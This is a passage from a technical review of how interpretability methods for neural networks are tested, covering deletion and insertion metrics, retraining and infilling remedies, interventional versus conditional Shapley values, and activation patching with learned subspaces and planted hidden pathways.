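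With stage responses of 0, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average evidence is 0.2 and the average contradiction is 0.05, which add up to the average absolute response of 0.25. Lei You proves that this is the only way to divide the response if the parts must add up to its absolute value, fragility is reserved for pairs with no final difference, and the sign decides the other cases. These conditions come close to stating the rule, so the theorem shows that the rule is consistent but not that it is the right one.

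The experiments are more persuasive. Across 30 image classifiers, some trained so that the effect of an object's colour reversed when the wall behind it changed, contradiction correlated at 0.96 with how often the predicted labels swapped, while total response size correlated at −0.04. In a study of 72 classifiers on photographs with altered backgrounds, the largest of the three parts matched an independently measured behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for size alone. Lei You had selected cases with nearly equal response sizes, so size could hardly have done better than chance. Changing only how the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80% and more than quadrupled fragility, but hardly changed evidence.

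That result suggests that evidence depends less on the details of the perturbation than the total response does. A response that DECAF classifies as fragility doesn't necessarily mean that the model is fragile in the ordinary sense. To test $x_1$ in the OR model, we compare (1, 1) with (0, 1), which give the same final output. If we start from (0, 0) and reveal $x_1$ first, the outputs differ by 1 until we reveal $x_2$, and DECAF classifies the whole response as fragility, even though the model has two independent grounds for its answer and can lose either one. If we reveal $x_2$ first, there is no response. Lei You cautions that the label describes the pattern of responses and doesn't identify its cause. The label also depends on the threshold. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the same earlier responses count as evidence or contradiction if the final difference is 0.051, but as fragility if it is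 0.049.

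## Removing parts of the input and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

Hiding part of an input can lower a network's confidence for two reasons. The hidden part may have contained information the network was using, or the masked input may be so unlike the training data that the network handles it badly regardless of what was hidden. A deletion curve records only the fall in confidence, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

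Suppose a photograph shows a dog across three of its quarters and grass in the fourth. An attribution map highlights the three dog quarters, and we test the map by turning them grey one at a time. We do this with two networks:

- **Network A uses the dog.** Each visible dog quarter adds 1 to the log-odds of "dog", and grey squares have no effect of their own.
- **Network B uses the grass**, which adds 3 to the log-odds. It ignores the dog, but each grey square subtracts 1 because it looks like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle.

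| Quarters hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog", network A | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "dog", network B | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The deletion curves are identical, although the map is right about network A and completely wrong about network B.

Hiding only the grass would reveal the difference, because network A's output would stay at 0.95 and network B's would fall to 0.27. For this reason, researchers often compare a map's deletion curve with the curve for a random ranking. The comparison is fair only if both sets of masked images are equally unfamiliar to the network, but one compact grey patch may affect the network differently from thousands of scattered grey pixels.

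### Evidence that unfamiliarity matters

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs masked in the same way reached 63.53%, so the masked photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole fall, however, because the original network may have relied on fine textures that the masking destroyed, and the new networks may have learned to use coarser cues.

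In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) found with four image classifiers that standard tests often fail to separate real attribution maps from random ones. They hid between 10% and 50% of each image, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and rescaled each test's results so that the attribution methods ranged from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the average real method was from a random map. The last row of the table shows their own test, which uses an image generator to fill in the hidden pixels.

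| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Generated content | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

These three classifiers are convolutional networks, which process an image by combining small local patterns. On the fourth classifier, a vision transformer, the last three fills scored between 0.54 and 0.59, and deletion scored only 0.19.

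A small gap counts against a test only if the real maps are better than random ones, and Hooker and colleagues found that the maps from several popular methods were not. Cohen and colleagues also have more direct evidence. Random masks changed the prediction even when they left most of a photograph visible, and some masked photographs were classified as a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "fountain". SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked best for the convolutional networks with all three standard fills. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this is because its maps scatter high scores across the image, so removing those pixels produces especially unnatural pictures.

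### The baseline changes the ranking

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50's predictions with 11 baselines, including random noise, constant colours, shuffled pixels and fills that preserved part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of attribution methods by deletion score changed greatly with the baseline, for both the ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

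Rankings by insertion score were steadier, but worryingly, this was because about 80% of the score came from images highly unfamiliar to the network, whereas most of the deletion score came from more familiar ones. Insertion therefore favours whichever method makes the image familiar to the network soonest. Picard and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by the distance between an image's internal representation and that of the nearest training image.

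Rankings can depend on the baseline even when unfamiliarity plays no part. Take the linear model $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (4, 1). Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 4 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks higher. Random noise that lowers a feature by 1/2 on average lowers the output by an average of 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$, which reverses the ranking, though both rankings are correct for the change made to the input.

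Picard and colleagues extend this to all linear models. Filling with zeros favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, as occlusion does for these models, whereas with added noise the best order depends only on the gradient. Their proof for noise has a sign reversed, because their noise is positive on average and removing the features with the largest weights first therefore gives the worst deletion score, not the best. Different fills test different changes to the input, so the rankings would not all agree even if every fill were perfectly familiar to the model.

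They also found a trade-off among existing baselines. Those that removed more information, measured by the drop in logits, made the images more unfamiliar. Many baselines weren't neutral inputs, because the network confidently predicted some class when the baseline filled the whole image.

Their remedy is to optimise an image until every activation in the network's second-to-last layer is zero, and to use that image as the baseline. It gave a better trade-off than the other baselines, but it has to be computed for each network. The activations are also zero only when the image fills the whole input. A patch of it inside a photograph still creates edges and combines with the remaining content.

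### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR) to make masked images familiar:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the modified training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the modified test images. A good attribution method should cause a large fall.

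They trained five networks for each combination of dataset, attribution method and share of pixels removed, which took more than a thousand training runs. The basic gradient methods did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did much better, but ordinary SmoothGrad did not.

The larger problem is that ROAR tests new networks, not the one that produced the explanations. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result is therefore better evidence of which features matter in the dataset than of which ones a particular model uses.

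Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed too. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features contained a shared noise signal, and a linear model can use the uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the informative ones. The original model would then depend on the uninformative features. ROAR correctly shows that the task doesn't require them, but this is the wrong answer if the question is which features the original model used.

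Redundancy causes a similar problem. If two features are copies of each other, removing one doesn't reduce a retrained network's performance, even if the original network used only the removed feature.

### Masks that reveal the answer

Retraining also lets a network learn from the shape of the mask. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. An accurate attribution map highlights the object, so the test removes those pixels. A retrained network can then use the position of the hole to classify every image correctly, so the accurate map gets the worst possible score.

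Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. The class information available to a retrained network is

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third is the class information in the mask that is missing from the filled image, and it cancels the second if the filling hides the mask well. In the left-right example with equally common classes, the three terms are 0, 0.69 and 0 nats, so the entire result comes from the mask.

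Rong and colleagues therefore use a fill that is harder to detect. Their method, *Remove and Debias* (ROAD), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With ROAD, the rankings of attribution methods were more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first. Retraining also made little difference to the results, so they skipped it, which cut computation by up to 99%.

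Filling removed pixels from their neighbours can restore the information the test was supposed to remove. For example, a small hole in a dog's coat, filled this way, still looks like coat. Consistency between removal orders is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both orders could share the same bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD, so an attribution map's smoothness can affect its rank independently of its accuracy.

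### Fine-tuning on random removals

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) choose the training masks at random so that the masks don't reveal the correct answer. They fine-tune one copy of the network on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of the input, and use this copy to test every attribution method. During the test, they remove a random selection of the highlighted features, never more than that share of the input.

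To check the method, they started with a good explanation and replaced more and more of it with noise. This gave six explanations whose correct order they knew. Removing the most important features first should hurt accuracy most for the best explanation, so a perfect test has a rank correlation of −1 with the correct order, and a correlation of +1 means the test reversed that order.

| Images and explanation | Full removal | ROAR | Partial removal | Partial removal and fine-tuning |
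|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

GradCAM produces maps of broad regions, and in the second row ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order. Partial removal alone recovered the order perfectly in the other three rows, so fine-tuning made a difference only in the hardest case. On film reviews, full removal already recovered the correct order, which suggests the problem is less serious for some text classifiers.

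Detecting added noise is easier than comparing two different attribution methods, so these results set a minimum standard for a test. Zheng and colleagues still test a modified network, although it is much closer to the original than ROAR's are. Because they limit how much of the input is removed, their test also can't show what happens when most of it is missing.

### Filling the gap with a generative model

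A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content and leave the tested network unchanged. Cohen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, which produces images from text descriptions:

1. Find the classifier's second most likely class for a photograph.
2. Divide the attribution map into patches and remove the highest-scoring 10% to 50% of them.
3. Ask Stable Diffusion to fill the gap, with the name of the second class as the prompt.
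4. Give the map a score of zero unless the classifier now predicts that class. If it does, the score depends on how well the regions that support the new prediction match the filled patches or the regions that already supported that class.

Requiring the prediction to change to a particular new class excludes accidental changes to "jigsaw puzzle", but the result then depends on what a second model can generate. ResNet-50 and VGG recognised Stable Diffusion's images for only 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the test is limited to photographs whose second class is among those 661. Filling in the removed regions is also slow.

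The test may itself be biased towards compact maps. Cohen and colleagues divide the map into patches because Stable Diffusion is poor at filling isolated pixels. It may also draw a cat more easily in one large gap than in many scattered ones. Random maps and SmoothGrad maps are both scattered, so some of the test's ability to separate real maps from random ones may come from the generator. In a study with 22 participants, people strongly preferred the maps that ranked highest on this test, but this is evidence of plausibility and doesn't settle whether the maps are faithful.

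Picard and colleagues object to realistic filling itself. They adapt an example from Ribeiro and colleagues about telling huskies from wolves, and imagine a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If we remove the snow, a generator may fill the gap with snow again because the husky is still in the image. The prediction then stays the same, so the snow receives no attribution even though it is the only thing the classifier uses.

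The reverse error can also occur, where a feature gets credit although the classifier ignores it. If we keep only the dog, the generator may surround it with snow because huskies often appear in snow. The classifier then predicts "husky" from the snow, and the dog gets the credit. This can happen only when the test hides several features at once, as Shapley values and insertion do. If the snow stays visible, changing the dog doesn't affect the prediction.

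### True to the model or true to the data

The husky example is part of a wider dispute about whether to fill in missing features with values chosen without regard to the remaining features (*interventional* attribution) or with values that are likely in light of them (*conditional* attribution). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes interventional attributions as true to the model and conditional ones as true to the data.

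Sarpong and Commey describe a disagreement over whether to use conditional or interventional attributions. Janzing and colleagues argued that conditional attributions confuse association with causation, and recommended interventional ones for almost all uses. Aas and colleagues took the opposite view for risk management, arguing that interventional attributions test the model on combinations of features that never occur, which can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

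A small example shows why both have a point. Suppose two features are always equal in the data and average zero, and compare two models at the input (1, 1):

| Model | Interventional Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $f = 10x_1 - 9x_2$ | (10, −9) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The models give the same output on every input that occurs, so their conditional values are the same. The interventional values describe each formula correctly, but 10 and −9 describe the effects of changing one feature without the other, and a user who sees only natural inputs will never observe those effects.

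A linear model's formula still behaves sensibly at (1, 0), but a neural network's response to a combination of values absent from its training data may show little about how it handles ordinary inputs. Interventional attributions are therefore most exposed to the problem of unfamiliar inputs, while conditional attributions avoid it by using information about the data.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* concludes that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions should depend on the application. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on snow needs an interventional answer. Someone who wants to know which medical measurements carry information about a disease may prefer a conditional one. But if "faithful" means reflecting what the network computes, crediting an unused feature, such as $x_2$ in the model $f = x_1$, is an error, even if doing so is useful for other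 purposes.

Conditional attributions are also harder to compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that they require a model of how the features depend on each other. Any error in that model becomes an error in the explanation. Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise that computes interventional values but uses only realistic combinations of features. This helps only if the data contain combinations that separate the features.

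### Training with masks from the start

Another remedy is to train the network on masked inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes models on a mixture of masked and unmasked text. A classifier given only mask tokens has no information about the text, but it can still predict the most common class every time. Models fine-tuned on ordinary text did worse than that on fully masked inputs, so the masks were distorting their predictions. Masked fine-tuning fixed this without lowering performance on ordinary text, but it took about twice as many passes through the training data and was unstable on two reasoning tasks.

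Madsen and colleagues apply the idea throughout pretraining. When training Steerling-8B, they divide each text into blocks and mask a random share of each block, from none to all of it. The model therefore learns to handle very different amounts of missing text.

One of their attribution methods, *integrated gradients*, however, uses inputs that this training doesn't cover. It adds up the gradients along a straight line from the mask token's embedding to the real token's embedding. The training included only the two ends of this line, not the blends between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as a path through states on which they trained the model. Replacing a whole token with the mask token doesn't have this problem.

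Training from scratch takes a lot of computation, and it can't help explain a network that already exists. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B also differs from those models in architecture and training data, so this comparison can't isolate how much masking reduces performance.

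Training a model to reconstruct masked words makes masks familiar, but it doesn't settle the dispute over conditional filling, because the model learns to infer the hidden words from the rest of the text. If a prompt mentions both Paris and the Eiffel Tower, hiding "Paris" may barely change the output because the model can infer the city from the tower. The small change correctly describes what the model does without the word, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the word when it was visible. The advantage of masking over generative infilling is that the network being explained makes the inference itself.

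### The same output by a different route

A masked input can also preserve the output while changing how the network produces it. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this *pathway rerouting*. They created extreme cases by optimising attribution maps directly for insertion score. On ImageNet, these maps averaged 0.73 for VGG16 and 0.85 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.49 and 0.57 for the best existing methods they tested.

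They then checked whether predictions for the masked images still depended on the features behind the original prediction. They switched off channels (groups of activations that detect the same pattern across the image) near the end of the network, one at a time. At each step they chose the channel whose removal most reduced the probability of the original prediction, and they stopped once that probability had fallen below half its starting value. Finally, they repeated the insertion test with these channels off.

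The optimised maps kept 79% of their insertion score in VGG16 and 82% in ResNet-50. Existing methods that also had high insertion scores kept 36% to 46%, about what one would expect if their masked images relied on the same channels as the original. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels had almost no effect on any method.

In another test, Zhang and McMillan started from an all-black image and optimised the mask for a chosen class. VGG16 then predicted the chosen class for 94.7% of targets and ResNet-50 for 97.1%. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the evidence must have come from the masking, which can create a pattern when it blends black with another colour.

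Their remedy, *ClipGrad*, optimises the map while blocking any update that would move an activation further from its value on the original image. The strictest version produced the chosen class from black images only 0.1% of the time, and its maps kept only 36% and 42% of their score when the important channels were off. Its insertion scores were 0.51 and 0.59, still slightly above the best existing methods. But one of the other versions passed the channel test on VGG16 and produced the chosen class from black images 95.2% of the time, so neither check is enough alone.

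These experiments show that a high insertion score doesn't guarantee a faithful map, but they don't show that ordinary attribution methods cause much rerouting. The optimised maps also had some of the worst deletion scores in the comparison, so using both metrics would have given some warning. The channel test can create unnatural hidden states by switching channels off, and a similar test on a vision transformer did not separate the optimised maps from two existing methods.

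Zhang and McMillan used only black, blurred and solid-colour fills, and suggest that more realistic fills may limit rerouting. Realistic fills may not prevent it entirely, though. If one hides a dog's face but leaves its tail, the network may still predict "dog" from the tail, even though it relied on the face in the original photograph.

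## Replacing hidden states and the problem of unnatural internal states

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state from one run with its value from another run, so unlike a grey square or a mask token, the inserted value is one that the network produced. An inserted state can still be unnatural in the run that receives it. Researchers also often insert only part of a state, which can create combinations that no input produces.

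### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the method with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find out where the model retrieves the city, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on this prompt and save its hidden states (the *clean run*).
2. Run it on a prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the *corrupted run*).
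3. Run it on the second prompt again, but replace one hidden state with the saved one (the *patched run*).

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the replaced state probably matters for recalling the location. Researchers usually measure the patch's effect by the logit difference between the two answers. If "Paris" leads by 4 in the clean run, trails by 4 in the corrupted run and leads by 2 in the patched run, the patch recovers 6 of the 8 units, or 75%.

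Patching requires the two prompts to line up token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models handle damaged text, therefore applies patching to misspelled and replaced words but not to deleted or inserted ones.

The direction of the patch also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes *denoising*, which inserts a clean state into the corrupted run, from *noising*, which inserts a corrupted state into the clean run. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. In the logical OR example, with (1, 1) as the clean inputs and (0, 0) as the corrupted ones, restoring either input alone brings the output back to 1, so each is sufficient. Corrupting either one alone leaves the output at 1, so neither is necessary. For a logical AND with the same inputs,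 each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

Replacing every state in a layer reveals little about where an effect is located. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that inserting one run's states at every position of a layer in another run exactly reproduces the first run's output, because the later layers depend only on those states. To locate an effect, a researcher has to replace only some of the states, and the network then has to process a mixture of states from two runs.

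### Noise or a matched prompt

A researcher can also create the corrupted run without a second prompt, by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares the two approaches, using noise whose standard deviation is three times that of the token embeddings. In one task, each sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then says that John gave a present to someone and stops before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Adding noise to the second "John" lowers the average probability of the right name from 0.481 to 0.129.

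Noise this strong is about three times as long as a typical embedding's deviation from the average, so the noisy embedding resembles no real word. If restoring a clean state brings back the answer in such a run, that state may be helping the model recover from nonsense, and the model doesn't necessarily rely on it in ordinary text.

Swapping one word for another keeps the corrupted prompt natural and provides a definite wrong answer for the logit difference. But patching can then only locate information that differs between the prompts. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks, so patching between them can't show where the model represents that something is a landmark.

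### Learning which part to swap

A hidden state contains many kinds of information, and replacing all of it changes more than the researcher wants to test. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns a subspace to replace. Let $h$ be the original state, $h_s$ the state from the other run (the *source*), and $P$ a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. The patched state is

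$$\hat h = h + PP^\top(h_s - h)$$

The researcher writes a simple program that the network might be following, with variables such as "the subject is plural". Gradient descent then adjusts $P$, with the network's weights frozen, until patching has the same effect as changing the variable in the program. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of patched runs in which the network's output matches the program's.

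The original experiments found perfect alignments for two variables, one for whether two things are equal and one for whether one word's meaning entails another's. But the entailment representation could be split into representations of the individual words, so a perfect alignment with a variable doesn't show that the network stores it as a single unit. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method by using a mask over the dimensions to also learn the size of the subspace.

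DAS selects $P$ for its effect on the output and can use any route that produces the right answer. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the network's own mechanism than the same accuracy with a subspace chosen in advance.

### Why patched states leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues give a simple example of how combining parts of natural hidden states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states fill a disk of radius $r$. A patched state that takes its first coordinate from a state at the disk's right edge and its second from a state at the top lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, 41% further out than the disk's edge.

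They prove that a set of states is closed under all such swaps only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. A set with any dependence between its coordinates lacks it. For example, if two units are always equal on natural inputs, replacing one of them usually makes them unequal.

The same reasoning applies to replacing the whole state at one position. The states at all positions of a layer form one long vector, and the patch replaces a block of its coordinates. Each block is natural on its own, but the combination may never have occurred in the model.

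Grant and colleagues also tested three methods of altering hidden states in trained language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. With every method, the altered states differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural states differed from each other. They stress that this difference alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

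### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A departure from the natural states is *harmless* if it has no effect on the later computation that the researcher's claim is about. The simplest case is movement along a null direction, provided the direction stays null over the whole distance moved. Grant and colleagues give another example. Suppose later layers depend only on the sign of a unit whose value is normally 1 for small objects and 4 for large ones. Patching a 1 into a run about a large object creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

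A departure is *pernicious* if it affects the output through a *hidden pathway*, meaning units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs. In Grant and colleagues' tiny network, adding the average difference between classes flips the prediction for one class-B input through a normally inactive unit, but it flips the prediction for the other through a unit that natural class-A inputs also activate.

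They suggest projecting the patched state back onto mixtures of natural class-A states and checking whether the flip survives. In their network, the projection cancels the flip that used the silent unit, but a short calculation shows that it also cancels the flip that used a natural route. Both projected states equal the average of the two class-A states, which the network doesn't assign to class A.

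A patch can also have effects that the tests never trigger. Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context input to the same network. When the context input is 0, the patched state produces class A, as intended. At 0.9 it produces class C, which no natural state would produce at that value. Ruling out such *dormant* changes would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

### The subspace illusion

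Makelov and colleagues show how a learned subspace can produce the right answer by a route the network doesn't use. Their example network has one input $x$, three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the signal.

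Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Replacing the third unit gives the hidden state $(1, 0, 5)$ and the output 5. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 5, even though this direction doesn't involve the third unit. The disconnected unit differs between the runs, so patching along this direction also moves the dormant unit away from zero.

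Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that some attention heads record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this information to predict the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this information in two places, the internal units of an MLP that seemed to play no part in the task and the hidden state after the whole block. The table gives the percentage fall in the model's preference for the right name.

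| What they replaced | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's units | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state after the block | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the later heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

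The direction in the MLP gets most of its effect from a component that cannot influence the output by itself. Removing the corresponding component from the direction in the hidden state reduces that direction's effect only slightly.

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. Such a direction needs a part that varies with the feature and a part that could change the output. The MLP receives the feature even if it doesn't use the feature. Its 3,072 units feed into only 768 output coordinates, so activations can vary along at least 2,304 directions without changing the MLP's output. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which strongly suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

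The same geometry may explain a puzzle about editing facts. Earlier work found that a small change to one layer's weights can make a model give a new answer, even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction in the MLP, and that it also depends on the null part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

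### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions will be common. They reject the word "illusion" because natural activity generally varies in null directions too, so even a faithful direction can have a large null part.

They support this with the three-unit network. Removing the null part of the third unit's direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the direction that carries the signal fails the test. Rescaling the vector to unit length, as Makelov's code does, removes the loss and brings the output back to 5, although they say it would make the loss larger. The test still can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The supposedly illusory direction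 also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the faithful direction's 1.8.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. They argue that the distinction is meaningful in GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix units from different components.

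Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right. They warn that a fall in the logit difference can look large when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the right name dropped from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by about 50%. This warning applies less to GPT-2's results, because the model's original odds in favor of the right name are about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces them to about 6.5 to 1. Their objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may encode nothing more than "give this answer".

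The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2, they too found an accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the hidden state, and both groups conclude that this MLP contributes little to the task. Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, also co-authored the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The remaining question is how often a researcher would mistake a direction like the one in the MLP for the model's own mechanism. A researcher who looked only at the fall in preference might make this mistake, but also patching the whole MLP would prevent it.

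### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the comparison between patching part of a state and patching all of it into a general check. They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. If one part has more effect than the whole, the remaining parts must shift the output in the opposite direction.

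Grant and colleagues give an example of how this happens. Suppose the output is $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$, and the first two units are always equal on natural inputs, so they cancel. The original state is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, with an output of 1, and the source state is $(3, 3, -1, -1)$, with an output of −1.

| Units replaced | Change in output |
|---|---|
| First | +2 |
| Second | −2 |
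| Third and fourth | −2 |
| All four | −2 |
| Second, third and fourth | −4 |

Replacing only the second unit reproduces the source's output exactly, although the network's decisions normally depend on the third and fourth units. Replacing the last three units has twice the effect of replacing the whole state.

A search whose score keeps rising with the size of the effect will favour parts like these. In six small models tested on sentences from film reviews, standard DAS found directions in the final hidden state that moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as replacing the whole state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, to reward matching the whole-state effect instead of exceeding it. In fourteen models, this brought the learned effect close to the whole-state effect. A very high score for a learned subspace may therefore come mostly from the objective.

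The excess doesn't prove that there is a hidden pathway, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also exceeds its whole-state effect, at 140.7% against 123.6%. But standard DAS exceeded the whole-state effect at most of the sites that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested inside networks, and at some of them replacing the whole state had no significant effect. A researcher who reports only the learned effect could easily conclude that the model stores information there.

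### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway, so it is hard to test methods for detecting such patches. Liu and Chen (2026) solve this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

A planted unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x - b)$, where $x$ is the input to an MLP above the patched layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value that $u^\top x$ reaches on any of the benchmark's prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. A patch can activate it by pushing the later state past the threshold. Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time, in four ways:

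- **Silent:** new units write directly towards an output token.
- **Hijacked:** the planted units drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** they drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** they drive 128 existing neurons but never push any of them outside its natural range. Only the combination of their values is unnatural.

In one task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including whole-state patches, average differences between classes, and several versions of DAS. They then switched off the planted pathways and repeated each run. If a successful patch no longer produced the intended answer, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

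### Distance at the patched state is a poor warning

Liu and Chen tested whether a patched state's distance from natural states can reveal a hidden pathway. They evaluated distance scores by their AUROC, here the chance that a wrong-mechanism success has a higher score than a genuine success, so guessing would give 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural state had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Wrong-mechanism successes on the pronoun task were therefore usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

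More elaborate distances did better in some cases, but none was reliable. This casts doubt on a check in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during language-model training. The check flags patches that lie far from natural states, and labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. It would miss a patch close to the natural states even if that patch used a hidden pathway. The size of the effect is also weak evidence about the mechanism, since a genuine patch is supposed to have a large effect.

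### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen propose testing the computation after the patch instead:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Patch the hidden state and note the answer.
3. Repeat the patched run, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the answer's lead disappears.

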